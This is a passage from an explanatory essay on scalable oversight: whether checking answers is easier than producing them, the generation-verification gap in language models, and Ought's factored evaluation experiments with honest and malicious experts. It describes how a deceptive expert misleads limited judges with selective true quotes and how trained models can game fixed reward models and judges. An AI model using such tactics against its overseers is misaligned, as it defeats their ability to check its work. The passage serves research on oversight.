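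Wentworth points out that the distinction between P and NP supports less than people often take from it. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are hard to solve, but that doesn't show how many of the questions we care about are easy to check.

Sudoku is also very easy to check in pieces. Twenty-seven workers can each receive the nine digits of one row, column or box, along with its clues, and the solution is correct if all 27 approve. None of them needs to know what the others saw. Solving the puzzle this way doesn't work, because a worker who sees only a row that lacks 2, 5 and 9 can fill it in six ways and needs the columns and boxes to tell which is right. Since checking a Sudoku is both easier than solving it and easier to divide, the puzzle is a bad example for telling those two claims apart.

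### Producing, verifying and choosing

"Checking" can mean deciding whether one answer is correct or choosing the better of two. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare both with producing an answer. Producing an answer means returning any one of the correct responses to a question. Verifying means receiving one response and deciding whether it is correct. Choosing means receiving several responses, exactly one of them correct, and picking that one.

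Choosing is the easiest of these. Anyone who can verify can also choose, by testing each response in turn. The reverse does not hold, because someone who can only choose relies on one of the responses being correct, and will still pick one if both are wrong.

If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check a response by comparing it with their own. Producing an answer is then at least as hard as checking one, and it may be far harder, since someone who can only check might have to go through exponentially many responses before one passes.

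This argument fails when there are several correct answers, because a response may differ from your own answer and still be right. Producing a correct answer also gets easier as A, the set of correct answers, grows. If you draw responses at random from S and test each one, you need |S|/|A| attempts on average, or ten when one response in ten is correct. Chandak and colleagues compare this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though it can still be hard to say exactly where its edge is.

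One example is naming two networks that are not the same network with the points relabeled. Producing a pair is easy, because any two networks with different numbers of connections will do. Verifying someone else's pair can be much harder, especially if the networks are large and nearly alike. The difficulty of checking depends on how complicated the line between right and wrong answers is. Having many correct answers does not always make checking hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for instance, but you can recognize one from its last digit.

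Open-ended questions tend to have many acceptable answers and a complicated line between acceptable and unacceptable ones. An adviser on medical research can avoid doubtful cases by proposing a program that is clearly worth funding, but a judge has to assess every proposal received, including one that someone designed to look acceptable.

Chandak and colleagues also measured all three abilities on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models did far better at choosing than at verifying or producing. Their scores for verifying and producing were close, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. But verification was scored strictly, because a model had to accept the correct option and reject every wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 60%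 of the questions.

The high scores for choosing may come from judges relying on the fact that wrong answers often look different from right ones in ways unrelated to the question. The researchers trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It succeeded on 41% of MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and on 83% of TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives 50%. A capable malicious expert would remove the differences that make this possible.

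In some tasks, checking is much easier to learn than producing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the model picked the right route 99.3% of the time. When asked to write a route itself, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

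This is possible because the model scores a route as β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model would write the route, π₀ is that probability before training, and β is a fixed number. For correct routes to score higher than wrong ones by a margin δ, training has to raise their probability by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ is three times β, that factor is about 20. A model that had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct route before training could then rank routes perfectly with only a one-in-50-million chance of writing one.

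### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system judges answers and how well it produces them. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early attempt to measure something like it in language models. The researchers had a model write two summaries of what a passage said about a topic, kept the one the model itself rated higher, and tested whether the kept summaries were better than the average one.

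The answers that models picked were usually better than their average answers. The same held for simpler tasks such as addition, unless a model couldn't do the task at all. But a model that picked between its two answers at random would do no better than its average, so any judgment better than chance produces an improvement. The experiment therefore shows that a model's judgment can improve its output, but it can't show that judging answers is easier than producing them.

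The same paper also reports a comparison more directly relevant to factored evaluation. For summaries, the models were better at detecting a flaw than at writing a critique that showed a person what it was, and larger models did not narrow this gap. Critiques did better for addition and for reading comprehension questions. The researchers suspected that a model could sometimes recognize who had written a summary and knew whose summaries tended to be weaker. A judge who sees only a small part of the material cannot use a vague impression of this kind, so someone has to put the flaw into words.

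Critiques from a model helped people find flaws. The researchers asked some labelers to write summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. Confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, but even with critiques the labelers missed more than half of the intended flaws.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied the gap for simple factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, then asked each model either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right.

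All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could verify well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than verification. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones, the models soon produced the new answers but still accepted the old ones as well. A judge in this state could not choose between an expert who gives the old answer and one who gives the new answer.

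Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The first two columns of numbers below are their averages over the three kinds of fact.

| Model | Produces the fact | Verifies correctly | Expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
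| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

On average, these models show no sign of being able to verify facts that they cannot produce. GPT 5.4 has a gap of 28 percentage points, but a model that knows nothing can verify half of these statements by guessing, and it cannot guess a lottery draw. A model that knows a share g of the facts and guesses about the rest will verify a share g + (1 − g)/2 correctly. The last column gives this share, and five of the six models are within two points of it. GPT 5.4 nano does worse than guessing.

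Averages can hide cases where a model checks answers better than it produces them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its overall accuracy in checking was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% expected if it knew half of the scores and guessed on the rest. If two people disagree about such a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each claim separately, it accepts only the right claim about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. This is an advantage for checking, but it seems to occur mainly for facts that a model has encountered often enough to recognize but not often enough to recall.

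*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training models to produce better solutions did not make them correspondingly better at judging their own, although training them only to judge did improve the solutions they produced. So how well a model answers questions does not reliably predict how well it will judge answers, and its judging has to be tested separately.

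### Leike and Wentworth on checking

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued broadly that evaluation is easier than generation. Besides formal problems, he gives examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play themselves, and customers can compare two phones without being able to build one. Companies spend much less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if such judgments didn't work at all, promotions would be random.

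Leike's most specific example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, might take over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment, two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike considers this impressive for roughly a hundredth of the effort. But if each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers respond to the same things, which may not include whether the results are true.

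Leike himself notes exceptions, such as that writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. He also warns that checking may be much harder when someone is trying to deceive you. If you can't run a program because you suspect it contains a hidden attack, writing your own version from scratch may be easier than finding the attack.

Wentworth thinks these difficult cases are common. He gives a counterexample from computer science: writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. He believes everyday examples are misleading because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check, and because they tolerate a lot of missed errors. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent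 to review if they faced a death sentence for missing one.

The main reply is that a judge can reject an answer that is too hard to check. If you ask for a program that stops and can't work out how the one you receive behaves, you can ask for a simpler program or for a proof. Checking that 10,403 is the product of two primes takes 26 trial divisions if you start from the smallest prime, but only one multiplication and two quick tests for primality if the person who gives you the number must also give you 101 and 103. Much of the apparent difficulty of checking an answer comes from looking at it without the explanation its author could have provided.

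A judge can also have help finding flaws. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but that it is much easier to tell whether something is a bug once another model has flagged it. One of Wentworth's critics made a similar point and asked for an example of a vulnerability that is hard to recognize even after someone has explained it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they don't exist, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure programs. The critic had already looked at some entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and replied that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out, and that someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying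 out the attack. This seems to me a good answer for software, but Wentworth's argument is stronger for questions that nothing comparable to an attack can settle.

Confirming one flaw is also different from confirming that there are none. You can fix every bug that an assistant reports and still have no good reason to believe that the program is safe. Factored evaluation deals with this by giving one expert an incentive to find flaws in the other's answer. If that expert finds none, that is evidence that the answer is good only to the extent that the expert would have found a flaw if there were one.

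A judge may also get worse as more effort goes into satisfying it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a verifier: it must accept only true claims, take far less work than producing an answer, and hold up against a system trained to fool it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist only for formal domains such as computer-checked proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and model judges fail the third requirement when a system is optimized hard enough against them. When developers train a model against a fixed reward model, the trained model's scores keep rising, but the true quality of its answers eventually starts to fall.

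Checking also requires a standard, which somebody has to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models asked to list all the acceptable answers to a problem left some out without saying so. Writing a complete standard requires producing something, as answering does, rather than just recognizing whether a given solution is acceptable. For a question like whether to have eye surgery, nobody supplies the standard in advance, so the judge must also decide what would make one answer better than another.

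Leike has become more cautious about hard tasks that lack a clear standard. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he writes that people can still read and understand what current models produce, but that his group, by then at Anthropic, had made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He and Wentworth would agree that checking is easier in many cases. They disagree about whether the exceptions include the work that matters most, such as AI safety research, and the measurements so far come from tasks too simple to settle the question.

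### When an easy check does not divide

In all of these measurements, the checker saw the complete answer. The models that judged Hamiltonian cycles received the entire network and route, NeurIPS reviewers read whole papers, and spectators can see the whole field. Even if checking is easier than producing under these conditions, it may not be easy for a group of people who each see 650 characters. Ought's second reason also depends on the premise that checking stays easy when it is divided.

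Some checks are easier to divide than the work of producing the answer. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. Producing the path requires finding steps that fit together from start to conclusion, while verifying it only requires confirming that each step follows from the ones it relies on. If every step states what it relies on, different workers can check different steps.

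A contract is harder to divide. Suppose it has 100 clauses and two of them contradict each other. A lawyer who reads the whole contract may notice this quickly. If each worker sees only two clauses, there are 4,950 pairs to check, and if the contradiction only appears when three clauses are read together, there are 161,700 combinations. An expert who knows where the problem is can name the clauses, and one worker can then compare them. Here factored evaluation has an advantage over a tree of workers who have to search for the problem themselves.

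Sometimes no small set of clauses contains the problem. Suppose a company owns 30 machines and has promised 31 customers exclusive use of a machine on the same day. The company can keep any 30 of the promises, so a worker who sees only some of them has no reason to object. Workers can still divide the check if one counts the promises, another counts the machines and a third compares the totals. But somebody has to think of comparing the totals. Finding the right summary, such as these totals, can be as hard as finding a good way to divide the work in factored generation, although an expert can suggest one and the judge only has to see why it is relevant.

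Other judgments may not have a useful summary. A reader might recognize from the tone of a long review that its praise is ironic, though every sentence could be sincere by itself. If the honest expert can quote a line that reveals the irony, a judge with little context can still judge the review correctly. If the impression comes from the whole review, the honest expert has no short excerpt that shows it, while the malicious expert can quote plenty of praise.

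The OpenAI researchers describe another way division can fail. Judging a proposal for dealing with climate change may require answering difficult economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. An economist who knows both subjects can consider them together and reach a rough judgment. In a decomposition tree, the worker who gets the economic question passes on a question about the climate, the worker who gets that question needs to know about the economy, and the questions never become easier.

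## A judge who questions two rival experts

In Ought's example of laser eye surgery, the questions become easier. One expert advises against the operation, saying the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another recommends it, saying it will pay for itself over ten years in avoided costs and saved time. Someone who knows little about the operation can't tell which answer is better. Ought also assumes that the experts care only about the score they get for their answers, so asking them to be honest won't help.

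This person can judge some other questions directly. Suppose they ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and one expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" while the other answers "fraud, cancer risk". The person can read the posts and reward the answer that fits them better. An expert who expects this does best by describing the posts accurately. The person can judge answers about the factors mentioned in the most recent clinical trial in the same way.

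Judging which factors a patient should consider is harder. One proposed list contains fraud and mutations, the other appearance and effectiveness, and the judge can't tell from any single page which is better. But a judge who already knows what the posts and the trial mention can check the lists against them. This gives the experts a reason to propose good lists, so the judge can use the winning list to ask how surgery and glasses compare on those factors. The judge then asks what decision follows from the comparison and uses the answer to choose between "yes" and "no".

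The whole chain depends on the questions at the bottom, and their answers establish less than they seem to. The judge can check that a list matches ten Reddit posts, but not that ten Reddit posts are a good guide to eye surgery. If people with complications post more often than satisfied patients, an accurate summary will make the operation look too dangerous, and someone has to think to ask about that. The judge also can't learn from any post or trial how the patient feels about wearing glasses. Ought wanted to address such personal questions eventually, but started with questions about texts, which have right and wrong answers.

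### The rules

The root question in Ought's 2019 experiments was typically what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. The 650-character limit, roughly a hundred words, kept the judge from reading the whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to get a wrong answer accepted, could read all of it, and each proposed an answer. The judge didn't know which expert was honest and could ask them up to six questions before choosing an answer.

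Nobody could lie about a quotation or its position in the text. The position matters because a malicious expert may quote a sentence of praise and leave out the "but" that follows it. The honest expert can then quote the next sentence and show that it comes immediately afterwards.

Each question started a new contest with a different judge, who could ask more questions before deciding which expert's answer was honest. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything. The experiment needed new judges because one person judging every question would gradually have read much of the review, and the result would have shown little about people who see only a small part.

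After a talk in June 2019, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, described the experts' instructions. Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. The malicious expert was supposed to write a plausible answer that anyone who read the entire article would clearly see was wrong, and earned a reward for tricking the judge. The honest expert had no corresponding reward, and Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. The games therefore tested whether judges could recognize honest answers, but not whether a score can make a selfish expert honest, which is what the patient in the surgery example needs.

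People playing the malicious expert may not find the best way to deceive a judge. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Ought tried to compensate by giving malicious experts many advantages over honest ones. If judges had still chosen correctly, this would have been strong evidence for the method. Failures are less clear evidence, because the advantages may have made the game harder for judges than a real deceiver would.

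### A game about a ship made of ice

Stuhlmüller illustrated the procedure with Project Habakkuk, a plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. One expert, when asked whether the project could have worked, said it had fundamental problems, and the other said it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it.

The first judge asks for the best argument that it could have worked. The answer is that the television show *MythBusters* proved that a boat can be built out of the mixture, which is called pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is.

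This second question goes to another judge, who also sees two answers. One expert says the argument is strong. The other says that several claims refute it, including that the MythBusters themselves didn't think pykrete would work at full scale. The second judge asks whether this claim would refute the argument if true and learns that it would, so the judge still needs to find out whether it is true.

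A third judge receives that question and two answers that quote different parts of the article. In one quotation, the MythBusters conclude that pykrete is bulletproof. In the other, they build a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The third judge easily picks the second quotation. The second judge therefore decides that the argument is weak, and the first judge loses the main reason for thinking the project could have worked.

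The third judge didn't need to know anything about the war or shipbuilding. Both quotations were genuine, but a malicious expert who can't invent quotations can still choose irrelevant ones, and a more convincing choice than the one about bullets might have fooled the judge. If the third judge had picked the wrong answer, the second would have had no reason to doubt the argument, and the first would probably have chosen the wrong answer at the root, even though both had acted reasonably.

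Even if the first judge shows that one argument for the project fails, that doesn't establish that the project had fundamental problems. It would probably make sense for the judge to use another question to ask what those problems were. Stuhlmüller suggested asking about the best argument only as one possibility, and noted that it might not be the best question.

### What happened when people played

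Ought reported that by October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. That weekly total was about three times the hours participants had spent in all of the 2018 Mosaic sessions on factored generation.

Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. It didn't report how often the honest expert won, so it is unclear whether the judges were nearly reliable or not much better than chance.

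Ought set up the experiments as a game, hoping that participants would discover good ways to question the experts as they tried to win. Participants did develop some interesting tactics and norms, but many of these depended on the exact rules or on the text being a music review. For instance, a judge might learn to ask for the last sentence of the review because critics often put their verdict there, but this tactic wouldn't help the judge decide about eye surgery.

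Ought's own employees also struggled to come up with good strategies. They concluded that a few people would have to concentrate fully on the problem, and that a background in probability and logic would help. Shah thought this difficulty made it particularly important to train the people who supervise AI systems. That seems right to me, but needing such training makes the method less attractive. The original hope was that a judge who knows little could supervise an expert, and a judge who must be very good at asking questions is harder to find.

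#### Several judges for each question

Judges also made ordinary mistakes, as even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or select the wrong answer by accident. Ought didn't want the malicious expert to win because of these mistakes, so it planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote.

The Habakkuk game has five contests: the root question, the best argument, its strength, whether the claim would refute it, and whether the claim is true. If each judge is right 95% of the time, and any mistake leads to the wrong result, the game ends correctly about 77% of the time. Deciding every contest by a majority vote of three independent judges raises this to about 96%. Voting is simpler here than in factored generation because the judges all choose between the same two answers.

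But independence is a much stronger assumption in this game than in a task like counting nouns, because the malicious expert is looking for an answer that will mislead every judge. Voting protects against careless judges, but the judges have to rely on their questions to protect against a clever expert. Voting also adds work, since three judges who each ask their own questions create three sets of subquestions.

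#### The tree that never finished

The tree that ran for over two months was an extreme case, but its 42 subquestions are not many. A tree reaches that number in only two levels if one judge asks six questions and six more judges each ask another six. Participants took turns and could work at any time of day, so a judge might wait a long time for an answer that depended on several other people.

Unfinished trees are a serious problem for an experiment. Until a tree has an answer at its root, nobody knows whether the judges' strategy led to the right answer, even if the individual steps look sensible.

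Ought's remedy was a version of the game it called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree on one path to contest and concede the rest. This saves time in much the same way as debate does. In a tree with two levels and six questions per judge, the experts contest two subquestions instead of 42.

The drawback is that the game provides little evidence about questions that nobody contested. Suppose the experts in the Habakkuk game agree to contest only whether the MythBusters doubted that pykrete would work at full scale, and the malicious expert concedes that such doubts would refute the argument. If the honest expert wins, we learn that a judge can compare two quotations, but not whether a judge could tell if a television crew's doubts are a good reason to reject the argument. That question is arguably harder because no quotation answers it.

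Who chooses the path therefore matters. If the malicious expert chose alone and knew where the judges were weakest, the honest expert's victory would also be some evidence about the other branches, because the malicious expert would have had even less chance of winning there. When both experts have to agree on the path, the honest expert may steer the game toward a question that is easy to settle. Experts can also misjudge which questions matter. An honest expert may concede a point that seems harmless and later discover that the root answer depended on it.

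#### How much the failures show

Soon after Ought switched to evaluation, Stuhlmüller wrote that the experiments had been changing a lot from week to week. Their purpose up to then had been to find out how to improve the setup, and he thought it would have been a mistake to scale up any earlier version. This was probably a sensible way to design an experiment, but it left no long series of games under the same rules from which to calculate a success rate. Shah also considered the work still too exploratory for big conclusions.

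In June 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence for limited kinds of questions within about a year. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. In its August 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right procedure. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the procedure didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

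The games are therefore weak evidence against factored evaluation in general, but stronger evidence that people can't be expected to work out how to question an expert when given just the rules and an incentive to win.

### Four strategies for questioning experts

Ought's October 2019 update describes four strategies that came out of the experiments. Ought thought that none was sufficient by itself, but that each contained something worth developing.

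In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. Suppose one expert answers that a critic admires the singing but finds the songs repetitive. The judge can ask for quotations about the singing and, separately, about the songs. This makes a vague disagreement more specific, and it would work for many subjects besides music. However, an answer can be misleading even if all its claims are true. If the critic spends one sentence on the singing and two pages on the repetitive songs, both claims are true, but the answer misleads by presenting the review as mixed.

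In Liam Donovan's strategy, Malicious Credences, the experts estimate probabilities. The judge asks how likely each answer is to be the better one and which aspects of it are likely to be misleading, then asks for the evidence that would most help the judge revise these estimates. If both experts consider it 90% likely that the critic liked the singing, the judge can use the remaining questions to ask about the songs. But a malicious expert can make up probabilities, and the judge can't check them against the text as they could a quotation. The judge can therefore use the estimates to find where the experts disagree, but not to decide who is right.

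Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge always ask the experts the same question, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then carries out the procedure. With this strategy, the judge doesn't need to be good at inventing questions and can use what the experts know about the text. But the experts may propose different procedures. A malicious expert might suggest counting the words of praise, which would give the wrong result for an ironic review. Some judge has to notice this, and asking for a procedure to choose between procedures only raises the same problem again. The strategy can work only if good procedures are easier to recognize than good answers.

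The fourth strategy has two versions, Saunders's Factored Justification and Mati Roy's Factored Explanation. The experts first write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, with the main claim at the top and its support below. Judges then check the two arguments.

A finished argument avoids several problems that had made the games hard to run. Judges no longer have to think of good questions, because the argument already determines what they must check. The size of the tree is known from the start, and nobody has to wait for an answer from lower in the tree before beginning work. Several people can judge the same step, so experimenters can see whether they agree. But a judge who finds a quotation suspicious can't ask what came before it, so the experts have to anticipate such doubts.

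It also suited Ought's new plan. Employees would devise the strategies, and Ought would test whether participants could carry them out, starting with single-layer trees, where it is much easier to find the step that went wrong. The next experiment, published that January (Ought, 2020), followed this approach. Experts wrote short arguments about film reviews, and each judge received one step of an argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid.

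## Checking an argument one step at a time

William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought ran the January 2020 experiment on film reviews from the website of the critic Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false, and argued for it either way. Judges who had not read the review had to tell the true claims from the false ones.

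The argument was a claim tree, with a root claim supported by subclaims and each subclaim supported by quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted the argument using only quotes. A quote might show that the review doesn't support a claim, or that the first expert had taken a passage out of context. If the critic was joking, for example, the second expert could not say so, but could quote something that might make a judge suspect it.

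Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims connected the quotes to the root claim, and each judge saw only one step of the argument. Suppose one subclaim about gender relations is that the heroine turns down a marriage proposal to keep her job. One judge sees the root claim, all of the subclaims and any rebuttals, and estimates how likely the root claim is if all of the subclaims are true. Another judge sees the subclaim about the proposal, with quotes for and against it, and estimates how likely it is to be true. The first judge can't check what the heroine did, and the second may not know that the argument is about gender relations. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before choosing a winner.

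A judge who evaluated quotes saw at most 200 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal, from a review that might have 5,000. The judges gave their answers as probabilities and explained them in writing. Ought made trees for 51 reviews and analyzed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps. The judges made 2,722 judgments in total: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2.

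### From estimates to a verdict

Ought combined several people's estimates of the same step using a rule with two adjustable numbers, a percentile and a threshold. A step passes if the estimate at the chosen percentile, counting up from the lowest, exceeds the threshold.

Suppose seven judges consider a step 20%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% likely to be valid. Whether the step passes depends on the percentile and threshold used, and Ought reported results for each of the following three settings. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the step passes, because the 25th percentile is 57.5%, halfway between the second and third estimates. With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%, it fails, because the middle estimate is 70%. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, it also fails, because one judge has serious doubts and the 1st percentile, about 22%, is barely above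 that judge's estimate.

Under the weakest-link rule, a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Because judges make mistakes, this rule wrongly rejects long arguments more often than short ones. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Then, by the same multiplication as in factored generation, a sound argument with four steps passes about 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps about 12%.

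False acceptances also become rarer, but only because judges sometimes reject sound steps. Suppose a four-step argument for a false claim has exactly one bad step, which judges wrongly accept 30% of the time. If they accept each of the three sound steps 90% of the time, the whole argument passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%.

| Steps | Sound argument passes | Argument with one bad step passes |
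|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |

In every row, sound arguments pass three times as often as flawed ones. If half of all claims are true, three quarters of the accepted claims will be true, however long the arguments are. With twenty steps, false acceptances are rare only because judges accept hardly anything. Arguments with two bad steps are easier to catch, since sound arguments pass nine times as often as they do. But a clever expert needs only one bad step, and will put it where the judges are most likely to miss it.

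Splitting an argument into more steps is worthwhile if the steps become easier to judge. Suppose that with twenty small steps, judges reject 2% of sound steps and accept 10% of bad ones. A sound argument then passes 67% of the time and an argument with one bad step passes 7% of the time, which is much better than with four harder steps. Experiments are needed to find out whether smaller steps are that much easier to judge.

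### What the judges got right

As Ought had intended, people who saw only the root claims could not tell which were true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is somewhat below the average for random guessing but within normal chance variation.

Ought described the other results using three standard measures. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Ought cared most about precision because it considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

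| Depth | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims, but Ought wrote that it restricted the analysis to 49. The difference hardly matters, because without the two extra claims, one true and one false, accuracy at depth 1 would be between 0.63 and 0.67.

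It matters more that Ought chose these settings after seeing the judgments. It had set a threshold in advance based on earlier work, but the new experiment was too different for that threshold to be useful. Other settings do worse, with depth-2 accuracy of 0.59 for the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold and 0.55 for the 50th percentile with a 75% threshold. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

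Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, and the judges evidently learned something from the quotes. If you picked 11 of the 49 claims at random, you would get ten or more true ones less than once in 500 tries. Searching through many settings makes a lucky result much easier to find, but Ought searched the same way at depth 0 and couldn't do better than two accepted claims.

The judges' reliability is much less certain. One false acceptance among 25 false claims is compatible with an underlying rate as high as 20%. The precision of 0.91 also depends on about half of the claims being true. If the judges were supervising an expert whose claims were true only one time in ten, and they accepted true and false claims at the same rates as before, precision would fall to about 0.54.

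#### Depth 1 against depth 2

At depth 2, the judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought did not consider this a clear difference, and the depth-2 trees needed more than four times as many judgments. The comparison also favored depth 2 in one respect, because judges who evaluated a root claim from its subclaims could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw only 200 characters of supporting quotes. Part of the extra text, however, was a fixed template with no new information.

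With 49 trees, Ought couldn't tell whether depth 2 did better than depth 1. This is the most important result for factored evaluation, though it is easy to overlook next to the better-than-chance accuracy. In a depth-1 tree, nobody divides the argument, and one person looks at a few quotes and decides. Success at depth 1 therefore shows that well-chosen quotes can help a person who hasn't read the text. Depth 2 would have to do better than depth 1 to show that dividing an argument helps. Ought suspected that the two depths might be too similar to show a difference, and called the comparison between depth 1 and greater depths one of the most interesting subjects for further work.

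#### Disagreement among the judges

Ought had expected to need several judges per step to smooth out occasional mistakes, but it found that people disagreed widely about whether the same few quotes supported the same claim. They also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including most of the steps where the expert knew the claim was false. Nearly everyone gave a high estimate for some true claims, but there was no false claim that judges agreed as widely was false.

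This may be why the best setting at depth 2 used almost the lowest estimate. If most readers miss a flaw, the one who notices it deserves more weight than a majority vote would give. Ought had planned to use voting to protect against careless judges, but this setting let almost any judge veto an argument. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, and a single judgment below 23% was usually enough to reject the argument.

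The judges rejected 14 of the 24 true claims this way. If all the steps were sound and equally hard, they wrongly rejected about 19% of steps, nearly twice the rate assumed in the table of sound and flawed arguments. That many rejections would occur if each judge were unreasonably doubtful only about 3% of the time. Adding judges would make the verdicts worse unless Ought also changed the percentile or the threshold. With twenty judges per step instead of seven or eight, and the same percentile and threshold, a sound argument of average length would pass only about one time in ten.

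The judges showed the same modest ability to find flaws in a somewhat less extreme setting. Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step and counted the trees with at least one step below 25%. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had such a step, compared with only one tree for a true claim. So the judges often found something seriously wrong with an argument for a false claim, but more often they did not.

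### Three ways to get it wrong

Ought examined each error, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted 9 false claims that the judges accepted and 12 true ones that they rejected. Its reported precision of 0.60 for this setting implies 8 false acceptances, so one of the figures is slightly off. Most errors had more than one cause.

#### A quote that needs the rest of the review

In an example that Ought simplified, an expert argues that a film features a group of high-school activists. As evidence, the expert quotes a critic's complaint that the film, which is about an anarchist group, treats activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and turns into "a movie about slumming brats". The claim sounds likely to someone who has read only these quotes, but a reader of the whole review would know that the critic means immature adults in their twenties.

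Ought describes such cases as ones in which the false claim has a probability above 0.6 given only the quote, but below 0.1 given the quote and the full text of the review. The second expert has to move the judge from the first probability to the second by quoting at most 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the necessary context was scattered over the whole review.

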